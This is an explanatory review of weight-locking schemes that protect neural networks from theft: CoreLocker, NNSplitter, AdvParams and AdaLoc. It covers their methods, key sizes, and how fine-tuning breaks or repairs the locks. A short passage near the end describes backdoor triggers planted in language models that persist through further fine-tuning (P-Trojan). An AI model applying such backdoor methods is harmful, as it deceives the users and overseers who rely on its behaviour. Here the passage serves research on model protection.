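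In practice both criteria worked. Wang and colleagues removed 5% by each method and compared this with removing 5% at random, averaged over five trials. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test pictures and network | Original | 5% at random | 5% by ℓ1-norm | 5% by γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | 94.04 | 87.41 | 10.00 | 10.03 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 94.71 | 85.23 | 10.01 | 10.00 |
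| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 93.52 | 88.31 | 10.11 | 10.00 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 74.53 | 57.52 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 76.02 | 62.79 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 72.60 | 61.13 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

Random removal left accuracy at 85–88% on CIFAR-10 and 58–63% on CIFAR-100, so the choice of weights clearly matters. How much is a little uncertain, because Wang and colleagues describe the comparison only as random weight extraction. If random removal took out scattered single weights while CoreLocker took out whole filters, it was the milder treatment, which would explain part of the difference.

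The right class was among the locked networks' three highest scores for 30% of CIFAR-10 images and 3% of CIFAR-100 images. A network that gave the same top three classes for every image would score the same. An attacker therefore gains nothing by looking at the second or third choice, though this might work on *ModelLock*.

The method also works on networks without the usual layers of filters. With 5% removed, the accuracy of a Vision Transformer, a newer type of image network, fell from 81.4% to 1.4% on CIFAR-100. The accuracy of the language model BERT in sorting news articles into four categories fell from 87.2% to 25.3%.

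### A weaker free version

An owner who removes less than 5% gets a network that still works, but badly. Wang and colleagues suggest giving such a version away as a demonstration and selling the key to the full one, and they point to online AI services that already have free basic options. They measured these accuracies on CIFAR-100, in per cent:

| Share removed | ResNet-164 | DenseNet-40 | Vision Transformer |
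|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 74.5 | 81.4 |
| 0.1% | 71.6 | 66.3 | not tested |
| 0.5% | 51.9 | 43.1 | 74.2 |
| 1% | 24.4 | 19.5 | 65.0 |
| 2% | not given | not given | 41.8 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Removing the same share damages some networks much more than others. At 0.5%, accuracy falls by about 7 percentage points for the Vision Transformer and about 31 for DenseNet-40. Wang and colleagues propose estimating the constants in their theoretical bounds from a few trial removals, then using the bounds to predict the accuracy. Trying several shares and measuring the accuracy directly would be simpler, since this lock needs no training. An owner could also sell part of the key, which would restore some of the filters, as an intermediate version.

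Overall accuracy may be a poor guide to how useful the free version is. A network with 52% accuracy could be right about half the time on every class, or it could recognise half the classes well and never recognise the others, which would make it a strange demonstration of the full model. Wang and colleagues give no results by class, so an owner would have to measure them.

### NNSplitter: a few hundred weights

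NNSplitter leaves all the filters in place and overwrites a few of their weights. A key for 300 changed weights would normally contain 600 numbers, a position and an original value for each weight. Zhou and colleagues reduce this to 301 by changing only weights that were almost equal, so the key can store one value for all of them.

To do so, the owner picks a constant *c* and a small margin ε, and allows changes only to weights for which

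|*w* − *c*| ≤ ε.

For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, *c* was −0.0012 and ε was 0.00008, so only weights between −0.00128 and −0.00112 were eligible. The key consists of the positions and the value *c*. To unlock the model, the user's program writes −0.0012 at each of those positions, which restores each weight to within 0.00008 of its original value. In seven of nine tests, the restored network had the same accuracy as the original to two decimal places, and in the other two it lost 0.01 percentage points.

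Zhou and colleagues set *c* to the average of the layers' median weights. Most layers have many weights near that value, so the changes spread through the whole network, which makes them harder to repair by fine-tuning.

Many thousands of weights may qualify, and the owner wants to change as few as possible. Zhou and colleagues find them with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out choices and receives a reward that depends on the result:

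1. A small neural network, the controller, picks one or more filters in each layer.
2. An optimiser searches for new values for the eligible weights in those filters.
3. The program measures the accuracy of the altered network. The lower it is, the higher the controller's reward.
4. The controller adjusts its choices to get higher rewards, and the loop repeats until accuracy stops falling.

If *W* stands for the original weights and Δ for the changes, the optimiser in step 2 minimises

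−error(*W* + Δ) + λ · (number of weights changed),

where λ sets the price of each additional change. It also has to keep every new value between 95% of the network's lowest weight and 95% of its highest.

With 275 weights changed, the ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.07% to 10.00%. When Zhou and colleagues picked the same number of weights at random and let the optimiser choose their new values, accuracy was still 91.35%. A much smaller ResNet-20, with about 280,000 weights, fell from 68.28% to 1.31% on CIFAR-100 after only 96 changes. The most weights changed in any of the nine tests was 876.

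In another comparison, the program picked filters at random instead of using the controller, but kept the rest of the method. It needed 26% to 125% more changes to bring accuracy down to chance. For the ResNet-18, the increase was 81%, or about 500 changed weights instead of 275. An owner who can accept a key about twice as long could therefore skip the reinforcement learning.

The locked accuracies may be slightly too low. Zhou and colleagues describe the pictures that determine the reward as validation data in one place and as test data in another. If they were test data, the search optimised the same accuracy that the paper reports. The effect is probably small, because the changes were so few and the drops in accuracy so large.

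### AdvParams: a few dozen weights

*AdvParams* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) makes even fewer changes. It alters the few weights that most affect the network's answer, adapting a technique that fools image classifiers by altering the few pixels that most affect it.

AdvParams uses the gradient that normally guides training. For each weight, the gradient contains a partial derivative, which measures how fast the network's error (the loss *L*) grows as the weight increases. Training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, while AdvParams moves a few of them in the direction that increases it.

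The owner takes 300 labelled pictures and a random selection of layers. For one layer with weights *W*, the program computes all the derivatives and selects the weight *w*ₜ whose derivative has the largest absolute value:

|∂*L*/∂*w*ₜ| = maxᵢ |∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ|.

It then adds to this weight the perturbation

η = θ · sign(∂*L*/∂*w*ₜ) · (max *W* − min *W*),

where θ is 0.07 in all the experiments. The sign makes sure that the change increases the loss. Finally, the program clips the new weight, which means that it moves any value outside certain limits back to the nearest limit. The limits lie slightly inside the layer's original range, at a distance of α times its width, with α = 0.05 in most experiments.

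Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5. The range is 1, so every perturbation is +0.07 or −0.07, and the limits are −0.45 and 0.45. If the largest derivative in the layer is 3.1 and belongs to a weight of 0.12, the weight rises to 0.19 because the derivative is positive. The program records the weight's position and the change of +0.07 in the key. If the loss keeps growing at the same rate, it rises by 0.07 × 3.1 ≈ 0.22. With a derivative of −3.1, the weight would have dropped to 0.05.

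The program then recomputes the derivatives and repeats the step, and it may choose the same weight again. After four steps our weight would be at 0.40. A fifth would take it to 0.47, so the program sets it to 0.45 and doesn't change it again. The key records the total change of +0.33. To unlock the model, the user's program subtracts 0.33 from 0.45 and gets 0.12 back.

The process stops when the loss on the 300 pictures passes a threshold, which was 15 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for the other two collections. If a layer reaches its maximum number of steps first, the program goes on to the next layer. The results were:

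| Test pictures and network | Weights changed | All weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, DenseNet | 23 | 329,677 | 91.01% | 10.36% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 47 | 850,864 | 92.02% | 10.86% |
| GTSRB, AlexNet | 48 | 23,398,080 | 94.85% | 6.94% |

GTSRB is a set of traffic sign photographs divided into classes of unequal size. As Xue and colleagues changed more weights, accuracy on GTSRB levelled off at about 6%, which may be close to what a model would score by always giving the same answer.

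A threshold of 12 is well above the loss of a network that gives each of ten classes the same probability, which is ln 10, or about 2.3. With an average loss of 12, a network typically gives the right class a probability of about six in a million, so the locked network is confidently wrong rather than undecided. With a threshold of 1, the three networks still scored between 61% and 69%, so AdvParams could also produce a weaker free version.

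Other schemes from the same period are similar. *Older and Wiser* (2024) mentions sparse fast gradient encryption, by Cai and colleagues, which encrypts a small proportion of the weights on a special type of memory chip. Chaotic Weights, by Lin and colleagues, swaps the positions of a large number of weights without changing their values. The survey *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (2024) notes that AdvParams and NNSplitter unlock much faster because they handle only a small fraction of the weights.

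### Why a few weights are enough

CoreLocker assumes that a network's performance relies largely on a small subset of its weights, which Wang and colleagues call impact concentration. They connect this assumption with pruning, in which researchers have removed up to 90% of a network's weights with very little loss of accuracy, often by deleting the smallest ones. CoreLocker instead deletes the largest. In the AdaLoc paper, Wang and colleagues also plot the weights of VGG-16, another image network, and the great majority lie at or near zero.

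The success of pruning does not prove impact concentration. The 10% of weights that remain after pruning are still a lot, and a network might spread its work so evenly over them that it could lose half of those too. Two filters might also do the same job, so that either could be removed as long as the other stayed. In *CoreLocker*, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that duplication and correlation among neurons make impact concentration harder to prove than the principle behind pruning. They offer their own theorems, but the comparison with random removal seems more convincing to me.

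They also trained 80 simple networks on MNIST, with 4 to 13 hidden layers of 1,000 to 8,000 neurons each, and removed the largest 0.002% of the weights from each network. Accuracy fell to about 10% in most networks with more than 9 hidden layers and more than 5,000 neurons per layer, while smaller ones lost much less. Wang and colleagues conclude that wide and deep networks are more vulnerable. But a fixed percentage removes more weights from a bigger network. By my count, 0.002% is about 75 weights in the smallest of these networks and about 4,600 in one with 10 layers of 5,000 neurons. The experiment doesn't show which of these two networks would lose more accuracy if the same number of weights were removed from both.

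Unlike CoreLocker, which removes weights the network needs, NNSplitter does its damage by changing weights that matter little. The weights it changes in the ResNet-18 start out at about −0.0012, so they are among the first that pruning would delete, and deleting them would hardly affect the network. They do harm only because the owner makes them large. One large wrong weight distorts its filter's output across the whole image, and the following layers pass the error on. AdvParams is closer to NNSplitter, since a large derivative shows that the loss is sensitive to a change in the weight, not that the network needs it.

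The effect also depends on which layer's weights are changed. Xue and colleagues tried changing weights in one layer only. In the AlexNet, changes to the first layer cut accuracy from 94.85% to 12.64%, but changes to any of the other seven had almost no effect. In the DenseNet, changing the first layer alone lowered accuracy to 10.75%. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern in VGG-11 networks, where changes to the first layer ruined accuracy and changes to the last lowered it by less than 2 percentage points. This makes sense because an error in the first layer passes through the whole network, but the first layer is not always the most sensitive. In Xue and colleagues' ResNet, the most sensitive layer was the 22nd of 58.

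Changing only the normalisation layers can also sharply reduce a network's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues reset every γ in a VGG-11 to 1 and every β to 0, which changed 5,504 numbers, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.39% to 13.77%. This fits with CoreLocker's success in using γ to choose filters.

### Data, key size and visibility

Before any update, there is little to choose between these locks on accuracy. In the AdaLoc paper, Wang and colleagues applied three of them to the same network, a ResNet-152 that recognised MNIST digits with 98.29% accuracy. It fell to 10.62% with AdvParams and to 10.00% with both NNSplitter and CoreLocker. The practical differences are larger:

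| | Deep-Lock | CoreLocker | NNSplitter | AdvParams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | All | About 5% | 96 to 876 | 23 to 48 |
| Data the owner needs | None | None | Labelled training and validation pictures | 300 labelled pictures |
| Training | None | None | A controller, trained during the search | None, only gradients |
| Size of the key | 16 bytes (128-bit master key) | About 2.2 MB for a network the size of ResNet-18 | About 1.1 kB for ResNet-18 | About 0.4 kB for 47 weights |
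| Traces in the file | Every weight looks wrong | Whole filters are zero | New values stay within the network's range | New values stay within the layer's range |

I estimated the key sizes at four bytes per number. For CoreLocker, 5% of a ResNet-18's 11.17 million weights is about 560,000 values, and the linked weights in the next layer may add to this. The key is therefore about 2,000 times as big as NNSplitter's, which matters if it has to fit into protected memory. *Deep-Lock* changes the most weights but has the smallest key, because the program can regenerate all the other keys from the master key. However, each query requires millions of decryptions.

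Locking a network without data is useful for an owner who no longer has the training images or was never allowed to keep them. Wang and colleagues list this as an advantage of CoreLocker over NNSplitter and AdvParams, and *Deep-Lock* does not need data either. Wang and colleagues also say that NNSplitter needs no additional training. That is true of the network itself, but the owner still has to train the controller and run the optimiser many times.

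How much it matters that an attacker can see the changes depends on what the key keeps secret. With CoreLocker, anyone can find the zeros, but an attacker must still work out hundreds of thousands of missing values. With NNSplitter, the positions are almost all of the secret. An attacker who found the 275 positions could compute *c* from the medians of the weights in the file, or simply set the weights at those positions to zero, which would probably work just as well. The positions are also almost all of the secret in AdvParams, because most changes are a small multiple of 7% of the layer's range, and the attacker can read that range from the file.

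NNSplitter and AdvParams therefore depend on hiding their changes well, and the evidence that they do is thin. Xue and colleagues show that the mean and variance of the weights stay the same after locking, but 47 changes among 850,000 weights would hardly move these figures even if the changed weights were easy to spot. The fact that every new value lies within the normal range of its own layer is better evidence. Zhou and colleagues apply a looser limit, based on the highest and lowest weights of the entire network. Layers can differ a lot in range, so a weight could meet this limit and still be far larger than any other in its layer.

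Zhou and colleagues see a weakness in choosing weights by their gradients, as AdvParams does. An attacker with some data can also compute gradients and may be able to use them to locate the changed weights.

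## What an update does to a lock

A weight key belongs to one particular version of a network. Owners and users often go on fine-tuning a model after its release, and fine-tuning can change every weight in it. Three different things can then go wrong:

- Training repairs the locked model, which then works for anyone without the key.
- The old key no longer fits, so an authorised user who applies it gets worse results.
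- The owner can lock the new version and make a new key, but has to send the whole model to every user again.

An update can force the owner to redistribute a model without giving outsiders full access to it. For example, an owner who locks every new version before releasing it has to resend the model each time, but never releases one that works without the key. In the AdaLoc paper, Wang and colleagues present these effects as one chain of events, in which an update breaks the lock, outsiders get full access, and the owner must re-key and redistribute the model.

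### How training undoes a lock

A locked classifier makes many mistakes, and fine-tuning adjusts weights to reduce mistakes, including those introduced deliberately. Many locks also leave most of the trained weights intact, which gives fine-tuning plenty to build on. *MirageNet* (2026), which proposes a rival scheme, objects that an attacker who isolates the few weights NNSplitter alters can retrain those alone.

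Suppose a single neuron multiplies its input by a weight of 0.8 and adds a bias of 0.2, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1.0. The owner locks it by adding 0.6 to the weight, which raises the weight to 1.4 and the output to 1.6. Somebody then fine-tunes the locked network on examples for which the right output is still 1.0. With an input of 1, the weight and the bias affect the output equally, so training lowers each by 0.3, to 1.1 and −0.1. This restores the output to 1.0 without the key.

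If an authorised user now applies the old key, the neuron gets worse:

| What the user does | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Subtracts the stored change of 0.6, as with AdvParams | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Writes back the stored value of 0.8, as with CoreLocker or NNSplitter | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Subtracting 0.6 gives the wrong result because training had already removed half of it. In general, if the lock adds δ to a weight *w* and training then adds *u*, subtracting δ leaves *w* + *u*. This doesn't suit the unlocked network, because training produced *u* with δ in place and part of *u* offsets δ. Writing back 0.8 restores the original weight, but that weight went with a bias of 0.2, and the bias is now −0.1.

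How much this matters in a real network probably depends on the lock. If the owner altered only a few dozen weights, the update may have barely changed the others to compensate, and the old key might still work reasonably well. A CoreLocker key restores the most influential 5% of filters to a network that has since adapted to their absence, which is likely to do more harm.

Locks with keys in the input can fail in a similar way. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes language models that show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Because the password is part of the input, further training on a small number of examples can teach the model to show the same abilities without it.

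### The update test

Wang and colleagues measured how well three earlier locks survive an update. They started from the ResNet-152 digit classifier that AdvParams, NNSplitter and CoreLocker had each reduced to about chance level, and fine-tuned the locked model on a different collection of pictures. Afterwards, the accuracies on the new pictures were, in per cent:

| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
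|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams, no key | 87.19 | 91.80 | 87.01 |
| NNSplitter, no key | 90.29 | 93.40 | 86.20 |
| CoreLocker, no key | 81.71 | 80.07 | 76.26 |
| With the key (same figures for all three) | 93.07 | 94.27 | 87.35 |

Fine-tuning a locked model produced one that worked without the key, whereas AdaLoc's accuracy without the key stayed at about chance level. On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned AdvParams model was only 0.34 percentage points less accurate without its key than with it, and the NNSplitter model was 1.15 points less accurate. The gap was larger for CoreLocker, at 11 to 14 points.

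One reason may be that training has trouble changing the weights that CoreLocker sets to zero. The gradient for a weight is the product of the signal that reaches it and the error that comes back from later layers. CoreLocker zeroes both a filter and the next layer's connections to it. No error passes back through the zeroed connections, so the filter's own weights don't change. The connections don't change much either, because the filter sends them little or no signal. The network then has to learn the new task without what used to be its strongest filters.

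In the bottom row of the table, the accuracies with the key agree to two decimal places across all three locks on every dataset, which is odd because the locks alter the network in very different ways. If Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned each locked model and then applied its old key, the results would almost certainly have differed. The 87.35% is also the figure they give elsewhere in the paper for ordinary full fine-tuning of a ResNet-152 on CIFAR-100. The row therefore seems to show what an unlocked network achieves after fine-tuning. It is a useful baseline for the other rows, but it is not evidence about whether an old key still works after an update.

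### Where the new skill came from

The network that Wang and colleagues locked could only read digits. It learned to recognise objects such as beavers and buses when they trained it on the 50,000 labelled training pictures in CIFAR-100. Its 87% accuracy without the key therefore does not show a serious theft, because this skill came from the new data and not from the locked model.

A thief with the same pictures would have no use for the locked copy. Wang and colleagues started their image networks from public weights trained on ImageNet, and a thief could do the same. Full fine-tuning from those weights produced the 87.35%, which is slightly better than the updated AdvParams copy and 11 points better than the CoreLocker one. The results also cover only the new pictures, so they don't show whether the updated models could still read digits, the skill the owner had locked, without the key.

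The result matters more when an owner or an authorised user does the fine-tuning. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a locked model on its own X-rays and assumes the new version is locked too. Anyone who copies the file then has a model that works on X-rays without a key. The thief benefits from the clinic's data and training, and the clinic may not notice, because the model works as expected on its own machines.

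Many updates are also less drastic than a switch from digits to photographs. An owner may only add newer pictures of the same classes, and a thief with a repaired model would then get the old skill as well as the improvement. To test this, researchers could lock a classifier, fine-tune it on a limited number of new pictures of the same classes, and fine-tune a public network on the same pictures for comparison. If the locked copy did better, some of the value the owner meant to protect must have survived in it. Several papers run a related experiment, in which an attacker fine-tunes a locked model on a small part of its original training data.

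MaungMaung and Kiya included part of this comparison in 2021, using their locks with scrambled inputs. They took ResNet-18 networks that they had trained on scrambled CIFAR-100 pictures in 4 × 4 blocks, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 for 25 passes through the data. The aim was to turn each one into a network that needs no key. They also fine-tuned an unprotected CIFAR-100 network in the same way. Besides shuffling and inversion, they tested a third transformation, which replaces the pixel values at secret positions with encrypted numbers. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were, in per cent:

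| Lock on the CIFAR-100 network | Only the last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.85 | 90.60 |
| Shuffling | 44.14 | 83.46 |
| Inversion | 36.70 | 83.52 |
| Encrypted values | 52.29 | 86.18 |
| Shuffling and inversion | 37.67 | 82.40 |
| Shuffling and encrypted values | 37.00 | 79.67 |
| All three | 26.47 | 71.10 |

Training only the last layer left the earlier layers unchanged, and those had been trained on scrambled pictures. With the locks, the attacker lost 20 to 46 percentage points. Training all the layers reduced this loss to between 4 and 11 points, except when all three transformations were combined, where the attacker still lost 19.5 points. The locks made the stolen network a worse starting point but did not stop it from learning the new task.

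It is hard to tell how much of the 83% came from the stolen network, because the comparison does not include a run from scratch with only 25 passes. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 95.45% in 200 passes, so an attacker with the whole dataset and enough computing time would do better without the stolen copy.

### Unlocking before the update

An owner can avoid most of these problems by never fine-tuning the locked model. As with Sutton and colleagues' lock, the owner fine-tunes the unlocked original, locks the result, and sends users the new locked model with its new key.

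In *CoreLocker*, Wang and colleagues say their lock has an advantage after a significant update, because making a new key takes little work and no data. AdvParams needs labelled pictures, which an owner who has just fine-tuned a classifier will usually have. NNSplitter takes the most work, because the owner has to repeat the whole search.

The update test compares AdaLoc with fine-tuning the locked model and releasing it without locking it again. It leaves out the obvious procedure for an owner, which is to fine-tune the model and then lock it with a new key. Judging by CoreLocker's results on other networks, a ResNet-152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and then locked would score about 87% with the new key and about 1% without it.

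With AdvParams, the owner may be able to keep the old key. Suppose training on the unlocked network moves our weight from 0.8 to 0.9. The owner adds the same 0.6 as before to get 1.5, and the user subtracts it to get 0.9. This works for any update as long as the old changes still ruin the new version's accuracy. The owner can check this on test pictures. An old CoreLocker key would write back 0.8 and lose part of the update, so CoreLocker needs new values even if the positions stay the same. With NNSplitter, the error from using an old key might be negligible if the chosen weights have stayed close to their shared value.

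Reusing the positions also seems safer if a thief has copies of both the old and the new locked model. If the owner added the same δ both times, it cancels when the thief subtracts one file from the other:

(*w* + *u* + δ) − (*w* + δ) = *u*.

The thief sees only the changes between the two files. If the owner chose new positions for the altered weights, those weights may stand out because they changed much more than fine-tuning changed the rest, and one of the two files holds a nearly correct value for each. With CoreLocker, similarly, a filter missing from one version may be present in the other. Choosing new weights for every release could therefore make the lock weaker than keeping the old set.

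Authorised users can follow the same steps because they have the key, but letting them do so is riskier for the owner. The unlocked model has to stay in memory throughout training. The trusted execution environment that Zhou and colleagues have in mind is too small to hold even a ResNet-18, and training needs extra memory on top of that. The owner also has to rely on the user to lock the model again afterwards.

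### Sending the model out again

*CoreLocker* describes re-keying as needing few resources, but the AdaLoc paper, which shares six of its authors, describes it as needing many. Both can be right. A new CoreLocker key is quick to compute, but full fine-tuning also changes nearly all the weights outside the key, so every user needs a new copy of the locked model.

In the AdaLoc paper, Wang and colleagues argue that this becomes unsustainable when models change daily or hourly. They also report that 44% of organisations piloting AI models in 2024 relied on frequent updates, often weekly or monthly. That figure comes from a collection of statistics on a company's blog, and weekly updates are much less burdensome than hourly ones.

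The size of the model matters at least as much. A ResNet-18 is about 44 megabytes, no larger than a routine update for many phone apps. A language model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a customer who wanted a new copy every hour would have to download continuously at about 311 megabits per second. Resending the model is therefore a minor nuisance for the image classifiers in most of these experiments, but it would be a real obstacle for far larger models.

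*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for running AI models on users' own devices, would reduce the data sent by having the owner's server transmit only the differences between the old and new weights. It estimates that a minor update to 2–5% of the weights would take 95–98% less bandwidth than a full copy. If the changed weights were scattered, the server would also have to send their positions, and the saving would fall to 85–94%, assuming two bytes per weight and four per position. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so this method would save almost nothing.

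Another option is to leave the main model alone and put the update in an adapter, a pair of small matrices *B* and *A* whose product the program adds to a layer's weights *W*. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 contains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. *LoREnc* (2026) applies this to locked models, mainly the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The owner distributes a damaged layer *W*′ and a damaged adapter *B*′*A*′, and gives authorised users a correction *K* for that adapter, so that

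*W*′ + *B*′*A*′ + *K* = *W* + *BA*.

For the next update, the owner sends a new adapter and a new correction, and the large file *W*′ stays where it is. This helps only if an adapter is enough for the update.

### Many updates in a row

The AdaLoc paper tests locked models through one round of fine-tuning, as do MaungMaung and Kiya, but a model updated weekly goes through 52 rounds a year. The number of rounds makes little difference if the owner unlocks and relocks the model each time. It could matter a good deal for locks trained into the network, such as those that respond to a trigger, because each round may weaken them further.

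The closest evidence comes from attackers' backdoors in language models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) planted triggers in models, then trained the models further on other tasks, including school mathematics and programming. With P-Trojan, a method that chooses the trigger so that later training is less likely to erase it, the trigger still worked 99–100% of the time. In another experiment, where the later training left out the original task's data and updated all the weights, the trigger worked only 67% of the time and accuracy on the original task fell to 81%.

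These results are mildly encouraging for a trigger lock if everyone who updates the model uses only inputs that contain the trigger. The training then never involves the locked behaviour, just as training on mathematics never involved the attackers' trigger. However, updates on ordinary inputs with correct answers undo a trigger lock.

Some researchers try to prepare a network for such training in advance. Their work belongs to non-transferable learning, in which the owner trains a network to do well on one kind of data and badly on another. According to *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025), a survey, most of these methods ignore what happens when an attacker fine-tunes the network on labelled examples of the forbidden kind. An exception is SOPHON, by Deng and colleagues, which simulates the attack during training. It fine-tunes the current network on forbidden data for several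 steps, which gives the weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θ*ₙ*, and then adjusts the starting weights to make the total

error(θ₁) + error(θ₂) + … + error(θ*ₙ*)

on the forbidden data as large as possible. In a key-based lock, inputs without the key would take the place of the forbidden data. The owner would have to guess how an attacker will train, and for how many steps.

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) goes further and makes fine-tuning harder on every kind of data. The altered model performs as well as the original and runs almost as fast, but training it takes more memory and time and becomes unstable at the usual settings. The method has no key, so it hinders honest users as much as attackers. An owner who wants nobody else to change the model may accept this, but the method doesn't help one whose authorised users need regular updates.

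## Confining every update to the key

Ordinary fine-tuning disrupts a weight key because it also changes weights outside the key. AdaLoc avoids this by training only the weights in the key. Since the rest of the network never changes, the locked copies that users already have stay valid, and the owner only has to send new values for the key.

The network must be useless without the small set of weights that make up the key, and training only those weights must work about as well as training all of them. Wang and colleagues choose the largest weights, arguing that these have the most influence on a network's output and also change the most during fine-tuning.

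### The procedure

AdaLoc works as follows:

1. In each layer, the owner computes every filter's ℓ1-norm and ranks the filters by it. In layers without filters, the owner ranks neurons in the same way.
2. The top 5% go into the key, together with the weights in the next layer that use their outputs. Call the set of these positions *S*.
3. To update the model, the owner fine-tunes the unlocked network on new data but changes only the weights in *S*.
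4. To lock the model, the owner writes zeros at every position in *S*.
5. The owner sends the new values to authorised users, who write them into their locked copies.

If θ* stands for the old weights and θ̃ for the new ones, step 3 minimises

error(θ̃) on the new data, subject to θ̃ⱼ = θ*ⱼ for every *j* outside *S*.

In the six-weight example, the two largest weights are −1.2 and 2.0, at positions 2 and 5, and the locked copy is (0.3, 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0, −0.4). If an update changes those two weights to −1.0 and 2.3, the new key is {(2, −1.0), (5, 2.3)}. Locking the new version produces the same locked copy, which users already have. The old key still restores the old version from this file, so a user can switch between two tasks by switching keys.

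The normalisation layers in many image networks store a running mean and variance for each filter, and training software normally updates both even when the weights are frozen, so the owner must freeze them too or send them with the key. The last layer must also change if the new task has a different number of classes. For example, a ResNet-152 that switches from ten digits to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 needs a new last layer of about 205,000 parameters.

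Sending 5% of the weights still takes far less data than sending a new copy of the model. A ResNet-152 has about 58 million weights, which take up 233 megabytes at four bytes each, and 5% of them take up 12 megabytes. Hourly updates to the language model with 70 billion weights would need a connection of about 16 megabits per second instead of 311.

Wang and colleagues describe the selection in two inconsistent ways. In their account of the algorithm they remove whole filters, as above, but in their analysis of the lock they zero the largest 5% of individual weights in each layer. Removing filters makes the key nearly twice as big. Suppose an inner layer has 100 filters, each with 100 blocks of weights, one for every filter in the layer before. Removing five filters takes out 500 of the 10,000 blocks. The layer before has also lost five filters, so each of this layer's remaining 95 filters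 loses the five blocks that used the missing filters' outputs, another 475 in all. The layer therefore loses 975 blocks, or 9.75%. At that rate the ResNet-152's key would take up about 23 megabytes.

The choice also affects which weights the owner can train. A filter with a high ℓ1-norm usually contains many small weights, which the filter version trains along with the large ones but the single-weight version leaves frozen. Wang and colleagues give key sizes as a share of neurons, so their experiments probably used the filter version.

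### Results on photographs

The main test used three image networks with public weights trained on ImageNet: DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and the newer ConvNeXt-V2. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each one on CIFAR-100, on Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object) and on Flowers-102 (102 species of flower). They compared AdaLoc with full fine-tuning and with two controls that also trained 5% of the neurons, chosen either at random or from those with the smallest weights. The accuracies with the key were, in per cent:

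| Pictures and network | All weights | Largest 5% (AdaLoc) | Random 5% | Smallest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 81.97 | 81.14 | 51.90 | 28.42 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-152 | 87.35 | 88.88 | 28.57 | 10.31 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-V2 | 88.23 | 90.17 | 76.47 | 44.37 |
| Caltech-256, DenseNet-121 | 84.79 | 86.52 | 38.30 | 16.45 |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-152 | 85.19 | 84.39 | 61.10 | 23.68 |
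| Caltech-256, ConvNeXt-V2 | 92.03 | 93.37 | 81.82 | 17.67 |
| Flowers-102, DenseNet-121 | 87.64 | 88.14 | 20.20 | 4.41 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-152 | 87.84 | 89.41 | 8.33 | 1.57 |
| Flowers-102, ConvNeXt-V2 | 97.75 | 98.92 | 54.12 | 8.24 |

AdaLoc beat full fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases and was less than a percentage point behind in the other two. Wang and colleagues suggest that training fewer weights reduces overfitting on small datasets, or sometimes happens to reach a better solution. The differences are at most 2 points and the table gives a single figure for each setting, so it is safer to call the two methods equal here.

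The controls did so badly that something other than the choice of filters may have limited them. With the smallest 5% of filters, the ResNet-152 scored 1.57% on Flowers-102, barely above the chance level of 1%. A network trained on ImageNet already has filters that suit photographs, so training only a new last layer usually gives much better accuracy than this. MaungMaung and Kiya's unprotected CIFAR-100 network, for example, reached about 73% on CIFAR-10 this way. The controls therefore probably could not train the whole last layer, or they used an unsuitable learning rate (the size of each training step). Updating the largest filters worked despite the same restrictions, which is a real advantage. But the choice of filters may matter far less than the table suggests in ordinary fine-tuning, where the last layer is free to change.

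A milder comparison gives better evidence for choosing the largest filters. Wang and colleagues drew 5% of the filters at random from the top 10% or the top 15%, instead of taking the top 5%. The ResNet-152's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 88.88% to 80.94% when they drew from the top 10%, and to 78.31% when they drew from the top 15%. Drawing from the top 15% also lowered its accuracy by 6 points on Caltech-256 and 9 on Flowers-102. ConvNeXt-V2 never lost more than 0.7 points, so how much the exact ranking matters depends on the network.

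### How big the key has to be

To choose the size of the key, Wang and colleagues trained between 1% and 10% of the neurons. A ResNet-18 did well on CIFAR-10 at every size, but a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 was much less accurate with 1–4%. Going above 5% helped little, and they used 5% for all networks.

The harder of these two tasks already needed the full 5%, so there is little margin. All the photographs in the main test resemble those in ImageNet, so the frozen 95% of each network was well suited to them. Wang and colleagues do not test images such as X-rays or satellite photographs, which might need a larger key. They also do not test a long series of updates, which might need one too because every change has to fit into the same 5%.

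### CIFAR-10 and the language tasks

The results are weaker elsewhere. In the update test, which starts from the ResNet-152 digit classifier, AdaLoc with the key reached 91.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.27% for full fine-tuning, so it made about 50% more errors. The gap was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, at 92.60% against 93.07%.

The CIFAR-10 baseline is not especially strong either. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.72% accuracy from fully fine-tuning a ResNet-101, a smaller network of the same type. That network started from ImageNet weights, which may explain some of the difference.

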